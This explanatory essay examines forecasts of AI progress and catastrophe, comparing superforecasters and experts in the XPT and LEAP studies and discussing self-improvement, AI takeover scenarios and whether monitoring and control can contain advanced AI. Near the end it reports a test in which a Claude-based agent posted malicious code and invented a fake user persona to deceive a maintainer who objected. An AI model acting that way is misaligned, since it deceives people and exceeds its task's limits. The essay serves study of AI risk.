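# Forecasts of AI progress and estimates of AI catastrophe

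## What is being forecast, and what would show that speed explains risk

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern either progress or catastrophe. A forecast of progress predicts how capable AI will be by some date, or when it will reach some level of ability. For example, it might give the best AI system's score on a mathematics test by 2030, or the year AI will match people at nearly all non-physical work, a level most writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). A forecast of catastrophe gives the probability that AI will kill a large part or all of humanity by some date. Since 2022, researchers have collected both kinds of forecast from the same people, some of them specialists in AI or its dangers, others generalists with a record of accurate forecasting.

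In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median generalist gave about 2%, as Hadshar reported with the institute's staff. One natural explanation is that the specialists expected AI to improve faster. If so, the disagreement about risk is largely about speed, and the next few years of AI progress should settle much of it. Otherwise, the two groups could still disagree just as much about risk even if AI arrives exactly when the specialists expected.

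### Who the forecasters are

The generalists are called superforecasters, a term with a fairly exact meaning. In the early 2010s the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, held a forecasting tournament. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the intelligence community picked more than 200 questions, about topics such as the price of Brent crude, clashes between China and Japan, and changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe. The organisers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scored 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so confident mistakes are penalised most.

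Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) note that superforecasters were chosen solely by their rank at the end of a season, which lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off as the top 2% in a given year. It also describes a second route, in which the company Good Judgment Inc. adds the most accurate users of its public forecasting site to the pool. Superforecasters have a real record of accuracy, but they earned it mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved fairly soon. Hadshar concedes that there is limited evidence that the skill carries over to technical subjects like AI, to distant dates, or to unprecedented events.

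Researchers choose domain experts for their knowledge rather than by score, and how they choose them can affect the result. For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the organisers wrote to research groups and laboratories but also advertised openly. One notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the forum of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a leading concern. The organisers later reported that about 42% of their 80 experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People already worried about AI were probably more likely to volunteer, though that doesn't make the experts wrong.

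The institute recruited differently for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues drew up lists of much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and invited people from them. Few accepted. Only 61 participants came from a list of 719 computer scientists, and 57 from a list of 1,640 people in industry. The researchers weighted the answers so that participants resembled the original lists in their observable characteristics. This helps, but weighting cannot correct for how worried people were before they were invited. XPT and LEAP therefore surveyed different populations of experts, and a difference between their results need not mean that anyone changed their mind. The choice of specialism matters too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts,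 found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned.

### Measures of progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. FrontierMath, for instance, consists of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days. Benchmarks suit forecasters because the results arrive on a known date and leave little to dispute. But systems eventually get nearly everything right, and then their scores no longer show which is better. The tasks are also tidier than real work. Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified problems, whereas in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

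The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR, expresses an AI system's scores in terms of human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person. The system itself is usually several times faster, and it can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. In January 2026, one of the measure's main authors complained that many readers overstate its precision (METR 2026).

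The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to keep tracking progress after AI systems reach top scores on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different tests. Epoch AI estimates each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together; when several systems have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, argues that such a scale also makes it possible to detect sudden accelerations. An ECI value is abstract on its own, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and becomes meaningful only when converted back into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

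Dates for AGI are the loosest measure. After the XPT, the institute defined AGI for its participants as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by AI. A later project asked about AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were learning from events or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

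Even a precise question can measure something other than the speed of AI progress. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP paper, gave AI a 2% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027. He explained in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the prize rules require two years between publication and recognition, which all but excluded that date. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, so the 2% was not a sign of scepticism about AI.

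### Three meanings of catastrophe

In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the 10% threshold for LEAP, as its description of the 2026 questions in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* shows. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes cases where people survive but permanently lose any chance of a decent future.

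The date and the outcome being forecast both change the estimate greatly, even within a single group. The median XPT superforecaster put the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, about 200 times higher for the later date. For extinction by 2100, the median was 0.38%, less than a fifth of the figure for catastrophe. Ord's estimate for AI is 10%, but it is for existential catastrophe by 2120, so comparing it with the 0.38% exaggerates the disagreement by an unknown amount.

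The gap between groups also changes with the question. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the XPT figures for all causes combined. Experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 1%, a sixfold gap. For catastrophe the figures were 20% and 9%, just over a twofold gap. In the institute's later debate between worried and unworried forecasters, the worried group put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the unworried group at 0.12%. Karger gave their estimates for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years as 40% and 30%. The narrowing suggests that part of the disagreement is about timing, though the date alone can't explain it because the outcome differs too.

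### What a median leaves out

Most of the figures above are medians, meaning half the group answered higher and half lower. Researchers like medians because one extreme answer has little effect on them, but medians don't show the spread of answers, which is very wide for catastrophe. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, observes that answers on AI extinction by 2100 ranged from 0% to about 75% in nearly every XPT group, though the highest group median was 4.75%.

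Suppose five people answer 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1% and the mean is about 12%. If the most worried person moves from 50% to 90%, the mean rises to about 20% and the median stays at 1%. Neither figure is the correct one, because the median gives only the middle answer and the mean depends heavily on the highest. A reader who sees only one of them can't tell that the original answers differ by a factor of 50,000.

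A median also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. On LEAP questions that let people state a range, Murphy and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

### The objection to "P(doom)"

Some critics think that figures of this kind mean very little. They are usually called "P(doom)", short for the probability of doom, and are often quoted without a definition or method. When Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, Shendruk replied that such a number is "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts rest on physics and long records, and air safety estimates rest on a century of flights, but there is no record of extinction by AI. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that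 forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models, and adds that pooling baseless estimates produces a result that is also baseless.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research produced the superforecasters, dealt with vague predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out a practical difficulty with doing this for human extinction, which is that nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true.

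Karger defends the forecasts on the grounds that people who debate AI policy already assume some level of risk without stating it, and that without "a reference set of probabilities" it is harder to say where they disagree. He doesn't claim that the numbers are accurate, and allows that experts and superforecasters may both be wrong. He compares the work to surveys of economists' inflation forecasts, which have run since the 1960s and show how expectations change. Others can also update a stated figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which AI models regularly revise their own estimates of such risks.

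That defence is mostly enough for studying why people disagree, since one can compare two people's answers without knowing who is right. The objection still has some force, because if risk figures are partly noise, the noise will obscure any link between people's beliefs about speed and their beliefs about danger. A weak link might then reflect careless numbers rather than separate beliefs. Karger himself says that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities well.

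### How speed enters a risk estimate

Divide the future into scenarios that don't overlap and that cover every possibility: slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, for example. In LEAP's slow scenario AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A person's overall probability of catastrophe must then be

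P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe, given slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe, given moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, given rapid).

This is a basic rule of probability, and anyone's answers must follow it to be consistent. Each term multiplies a speed belief (the probability of the scenario) by a conditional risk (the probability of catastrophe if that scenario happens). The table applies the rule to three invented people, using round numbers that are also invented. Each cell shows the speed belief times the conditional risk.

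| Invented person | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% × 1% | 10% × 2% | 10% × 10% | 2% |
| Ben | 20% × 1% | 40% × 2% | 40% × 10% | 5% |
| Cleo | 80% × 2.5% | 10% × 5% | 10% × 25% | 5% |

Ben and Cleo both put the probability of catastrophe at 5%, but for different reasons that can't be inferred from the figure alone. Ben agrees with Ann about how dangerous each scenario is but expects faster progress. Cleo agrees with Ann about speed but thinks every scenario is two and a half times as dangerous. Expecting faster progress could raise Ann's estimate to at most 10%, which it would reach if she became certain that progress would be rapid.

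The rule holds for a single person but may not hold for a group's medians, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Medians of scenario probabilities may also not add up to 100%, so Murphy and colleagues report averages, which do.

If speed beliefs explain the gap between experts and superforecasters, three things should be true:

1. The two groups should differ on speed, with the more worried group expecting faster progress.
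2. People who expect faster progress should give higher risk.
3. The gap should close when everyone assumes the same speed.

Speed can explain the gap in risk estimates only if the groups disagree about speed. If they agree, as Ann and Cleo do, the whole gap must come from conditional risk. Disagreement about speed isn't sufficient, because it would have no effect on people's total risk estimates if they thought rapid progress was no more dangerous than slow progress. The dates also matter, since groups that agree about benchmark scores in 2030 may still disagree about 2060.

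If most people resembled Ann and Ben, we would expect forecasts of speed and risk to be correlated across individuals, but other causes could produce the same correlation. Karger reports that beliefs about different risks were correlated in the XPT, and suggests that some people may simply see the world as more fragile than others do. Such a person might forecast both fast AI progress and high risk without basing either forecast on the other.

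The most direct check is to have everyone assume the same speed of progress, which requires conditional forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) uses an election to explain the term. An ordinary forecast is about whether the Democrats will win, while a conditional forecast is about how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When everyone assumes rapid progress, Ann and Ben both say 10%, so their disagreement disappears. Ann and Cleo say 10% and 25%. Cleo's figure is still two and a half times Ann's, but the gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 15, so whether a gap has "closed" can depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points.

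Forecasters also have to interpret the assumption the same way, which is hard to ensure. In the debate between worried and unworried forecasters, the two sides put the probability of AI passing the 95%-of-domains threshold by 2100 at 88% and 90%. Karger suspected that they might still have had quite different degrees of advance in mind.

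## Arguments that faster progress makes catastrophe more likely, and arguments that it does not

Ann, one of the invented forecasters above, thought catastrophe ten times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The formula doesn't explain such a difference. People who think faster progress makes catastrophe more likely usually argue that fast progress leaves less time to prepare, or that AI will take over AI research and push progress beyond human control. A simpler argument is that if powerful AI arrives sooner, it exists for more of the years that the forecast covers.

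### Less time to prepare

While developers make AI more capable, researchers study how to control it, security staff guard it against theft, and governments write laws. If this safety work takes a roughly fixed number of years, faster progress means less of it will be finished when powerful AI arrives.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard way of training AI on human ratings, made a version of this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026). He thinks developers would quite likely lose control of their systems during a rapid climb to superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything). A company could hold its system back, but its security is weak enough that someone might well steal the system, or the methods for building it, and continue the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year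 at about 10%* (Constantin 2026) reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the security would take at least some months, and possibly six to 12. If superintelligence is only a year away, companies would barely have time for a year of security work, whereas they could easily finish it if they had ten years.

The argument assumes that safety depends on the time available rather than on how capable AI already is, which is only partly true. Researchers may learn most from systems similar to the dangerous ones, and AI can do some of the research itself. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find the answer as they become more capable. If AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, the early arrival of dangerous systems would matter much less. Lawmaking is harder to speed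 up because parliaments work at much the same pace regardless of what AI can do.

Extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "We need more time". Someone who expects companies to neglect safety however fast AI progresses would see less benefit in a delay.

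### AI research done by AI

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does research faster. Whether this process speeds up or slows down depends on how much faster and how much harder research gets with each step. Suppose each step makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next step needs 1.2 times as much research because the easy ideas have been used. Each step then takes 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 80%, as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 9.6 and the one after that 7.7. At this rate, any number of steps would fit into five years, so something else, such as a shortage of chips, would have to end the process. If each step instead needs twice as much research as the one before, the first three steps take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down even though AI is helping.

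Smith (2026) sums up the evidence on both sides in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it has cost more than the last and that new ideas are probably getting harder to find. By contrast, METR estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR relied partly on data that Anthropic has not published, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. The acceleration so far also doesn't show that the process will sustain itself, since a company can speed up for a while by spending more.

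*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes how sustained acceleration could lead to catastrophe. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and its forecast centres on a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The authors think companies are not on track to align such a system, meaning to make it pursue the goals they intend. A misaligned system would then be designing its own successors. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe, which would make it harder for anyone to stop.

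Most of the danger in this account comes from alignment failing, and the acceleration makes that failure harder to correct. A reader who thought AI was easy to align or control could accept every date in the forecast and still consider the risk low.

### How the end date changes the comparison

The calendar argument does not depend on a theory of how AI causes harm. Suppose Dora is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030, and Finn is certain that it will arrive in 2050. The table gives their risk estimates under three invented assumptions about the danger.

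| Assumption | Dora, by 2035 | Finn, by 2035 | Dora, by 2100 | Finn, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI carries a 10% risk in total, spread evenly over its first ten years | 5% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI carries a 0.2% risk in every year that it exists | 1% | 0% | 13% | 9.5% |
| The total over the first ten years is 20% if AGI arrives in 2030, and 10% if it arrives in 2050 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

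Dora and Finn disagree completely about the risk by 2035 under every assumption, because Finn expects no AGI by then. Their estimates for 2100 are the same if the danger is confined to the first decade of AGI, since both expect that decade to be over. If the yearly risk is constant, Dora's estimate for 2100 is higher only because she counts 70 years of AGI and Finn counts 50, so it is at most 1.4 times his, whatever the yearly risk. Their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of two only under the last assumption, that an early arrival makes AGI itself more dangerous.

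In the XPT, the AI specialists' median risk of catastrophe by 2100 was almost six times the superforecasters'. If both groups assumed the same constant yearly risk after AGI arrived, and the specialists expected AGI in 2030, the superforecasters would have to expect it in about 2088 to reach their lower figure.

Real forecasters are not certain when AGI will arrive, so timing affects their risk estimates more than it affects Dora's and Finn's. Someone who sees a 50% chance that AGI will not arrive this century must halve their estimate of the risk by 2100. Disagreement about timing can therefore produce a large gap between estimates for 2100, but mainly if one side thinks AGI may come very late or not at all.

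An arrival date also leaves out how fast AI improves afterwards. Dora might expect AI to improve gradually from 2030, while Finn expects it to jump suddenly to superintelligence in 2050. By the argument about self-improving AI, Finn would have more reason to worry than Dora, despite the later date. Asking them what AI will be able to do in 2030 would not show how fast they expect it to improve after it arrives.

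### Short timelines and high risk in November 2026

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Shortly before, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, a figure later revised to about 75%. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

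Christiano gave his forecast that month at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could also leave everyone alive, so his forecast is not an estimate of AI catastrophe in the sense of more than 10% of people dying.

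Christiano told Patel that the risk of takeover in the next year alone was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He put the chance of superintelligence within the year at about a third if nobody slowed down. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but Constantin notes that he was speaking as a private citizen.

Much of his alarm comes from how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be, rather than from how soon he expects it. If AI could take over within the year only by becoming superintelligent, then a takeover risk above 10% and a one-third chance of superintelligence imply a takeover risk above 30% if superintelligence arrives. Someone who accepted the one-third chance but put that conditional risk at 3% would estimate a 1% chance of takeover.

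Mowshowitz differs from the AI Futures Project in the other direction, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He still thinks humanity could realistically lose control of its future that year, though he considers this unlikely.

### The case that society sets the pace

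Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and they expect AI to transform society over decades. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations, who reorganise their work around them. They argue that different factors limit the speed of each stage, and that a better AI model removes few of these limits.

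*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives their clearest argument that slow change makes AI safer. They argue that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when people develop it, so there are many opportunities to intervene and the speed at which capabilities improve matters less. They expect this to hold even if AI improves itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and better technical design can't remove them.

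Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the original essay that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and future AI may learn better. The group also thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most cautious. Hospitals have been slow to adopt specialised prediction tools, but one study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two sides also disagree about current use, and Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point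 more than the year before.

The stronger reply about catastrophe is that AI companies face little regulation and use their newest models immediately, so AI could accelerate AI research long before most hospitals or factories had adopted it. Slow diffusion protects people from harms that require widespread use, but much less from a system that escapes control inside the company that built it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also respond to that danger by arguing that people can control AI without aligning it, by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting its access. In their guide, they say this is not even particularly hard, and acknowledge that a reader may accept their economic argument without accepting the one about safety. The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that it would work on far more capable AI.

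The dispute therefore depends largely on whether people stay involved in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a later note about Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any task people can specify, and that people will do the hard-to-formalise work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it keeps people in control, but warns that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove it.

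People can expect fast AI progress and still be relatively unworried about it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. They also had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They do not dismiss the risks, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to put probabilities on their original predictions. The unworried group in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate is a clearer example. Its members expected highly capable AI by 2100 about as confidently as the worried group did, but saw very little risk by then.

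### Warnings, and slow ways to lose control

Another reason for optimism is that weaker AI should cause smaller accidents first. Companies would then fear lawsuits, governments would regulate, and developers would correct the faults before more powerful systems repeated them. But if this is right, speed matters more, because people need time between the warning and the catastrophe to act on what they learn.

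They also have to recognise the warning. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts an example that Christiano gave in Toronto, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When the software's human maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second persona, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade them that the code was reasonable. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better, but he admits that few people share this view, so a warning that worries one expert may not change what companies do.

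Slow progress could also lead to catastrophe. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is sympathetic to the sceptics but argues that their best arguments concern only speed and scale. At most, those arguments show that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than the AI Futures Project expects, not where it will eventually lead. If AI became better than people at running companies and armies, people might hand over control little by little. Mowshowitz likewise expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, rather than lose it all at once. This argument assumes that people would fail to notice or reverse the trend over several decades, which seems less likely than failing to do so in one year.

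People who expect slow progress and high risk seem to be rarer in the public debate. The AI Futures Project argues for preparing even if the crisis is 25 to 200 years away, but it expects the crisis sooner. The unworried debaters come closer to this combination, since their estimate for bad outcomes is much higher over the next 1,000 years. The rarity may be partly because people who expect dangerous AI in 2100 have little reason to speak publicly about it now. If so, the link between short timelines and high risk would look stronger among public figures than it is among forecasters in general.

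## The 2022 forecasting tournament: risk estimates, benchmark forecasts and how they turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the XPT, drew on a broader sample than the small and unusual group of people who argue about AI in public. Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast both AI progress over the next few years and AI risk over the rest of the century. Some of the short-range questions now have answers, so we can check who was right about progress and whether those people were also the most worried about risk.

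Karger and Tetlock began planning the tournament in 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some people claimed to have predicted a disaster like Covid-19, but that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what specialists thought about risks on that scale. Many writers cited the probabilities in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which were one philosopher's judgement.

### Teams, questions and prizes

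The organisers recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and nine in climate. The medians for AI experts therefore come from about 30 people, and could shift if a few of them dropped out.

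The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had concluded. Participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and their explanations totalled more than five million words.

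The tournament had 59 questions, according to Clancy (2023) in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. All participants had to answer those about catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions on topics such as AI benchmarks, energy and weapons. The organisers spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

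The tournament had so many questions that participants had little time for each. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length from an account of the debate by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. The organisers asked each member of his team to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger has since said that he would ask fewer questions next time.

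Participants could earn money for persuading people as well as for being right. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. For short-range forecasts, the organisers set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, people get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who believes that an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 by reporting 20%, compared with 0.20 by reporting 0% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

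### Scoring a forecast for 2100

Paying people once the outcome is known would not encourage accurate long-range forecasts, because a small payment in 2100 is too distant to motivate anyone and nobody could collect one after human extinction. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which people predict each other's answers. On each long-range question, participants gave their own estimate, then predicted the superforecasters' answer and the experts' answer. They earned money for the accuracy of those two predictions, which the organisers could check immediately.

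The method is based on the idea that the best way to predict how careful people will answer a question is to think carefully about it yourself. This depends on whose answers one has to predict. Karger points out that someone predicting a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject might just say 50%. He and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions with known outcomes. A third had no incentive, a third were paid for accuracy, and a third were paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

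The XPT's headline figures are the participants' own estimates, for which nobody paid them. Hadshar describes the tournament's long-range forecasts as incentivised, but this is only indirectly true of those figures.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median estimate of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. Hadshar also cautions that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with one another for years. Skill at predicting acquaintances' forecasts may have little to do with skill at predicting what AI will do by 2100.

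### The estimates, and what debate did to them

The table gives the medians at the end of the tournament, as Hadshar reports them.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

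The experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 and nearly six times for 2100. Some narrowing would make sense if the experts expected dangerous AI to arrive sooner than the superforecasters did. But most of the narrowing happens before 2050, and the estimates for 2030 are so small that the ratio between them may not mean much. If the two groups disagreed only about timing, the ratio should have fallen more between 2050 and 2100.

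Months of argument did little to resolve the disagreement. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 went from 0.5% before any discussion to 0.38% at the end, while AI experts' estimate went from 6% to 3%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, almost entirely because the experts lowered their estimate, but theirs was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doubts that persuasion caused the change, since the experts may have been reacting to the news. The usual tests of significance also assume that people's forecasts are independent, which isn't true of teammates. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and if the most worried experts were the most likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thinks the people who left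 would not have changed their forecasts much anyway.

The two sides did debate whether AI could or would kill everyone. In Hadshar's summary of the team write-ups, sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that AI would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places, and that people would fight back. Those who were worried replied that AI could use engineered diseases or attack supply chains, and might only have to succeed once. Other exchanges made no progress. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, to which a superforecaster replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion and not evidence. McCluskey had one clear success, with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand causes. After he referred them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they came to see the problem as possibly solvable, though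 he suspected they had other doubts they never explained.

Participants typed their arguments on an online platform, often days apart, and did not have to speak to each other. That may be a poor way to change minds. The institute later ran a longer, more closely guided debate about AI alone, which also produced little agreement.

### Did the worried participants expect faster progress?

Karger's team compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found very few short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed. If beliefs about speed explained beliefs about risk, the most worried participants should have forecast the fastest progress. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that people with strong fears about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant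 future but not for the next few years.

This is evidence against the simple version of the speed explanation, that worried people expected rapid progress by 2025 and unworried people did not. It is much weaker evidence about their expectations for the middle of the century. The organisers' original report, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, attributes the superforecasters' doubts mainly to something other than an expected slowdown in AI, but adds that views on the likelihood of AGI "do seem important".

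The experts' median date for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. Karger found it striking that people who disagreed so much about risk were only 12 to 14 years apart on progress.

On its own, a 14-year gap in when people expect advanced AI can explain only a small part of the difference in their estimates of catastrophe. Suppose advanced AI brings the same small risk every year once it exists. Someone who expects it in 2046 counts 54 years of risk before 2100, and someone who expects it in 2060 counts 40. The first person's estimate would be at most 1.35 times the second's, but the actual medians for catastrophe differ by a factor of nearly six.

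The two groups may have meant different things by advanced AI. The superforecasters had given a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under the institute's definition based on replacing human labour. Most superforecasters evidently did not think that a system with the listed abilities would transform the economy soon afterwards.

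Apart from risk itself, economic growth was one of the subjects the groups disagreed about most. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this is a key reason they disagreed about risk. A person can expect very capable AI and still think that companies and governments will absorb it slowly, much as Narayanan and Kapoor later argued.

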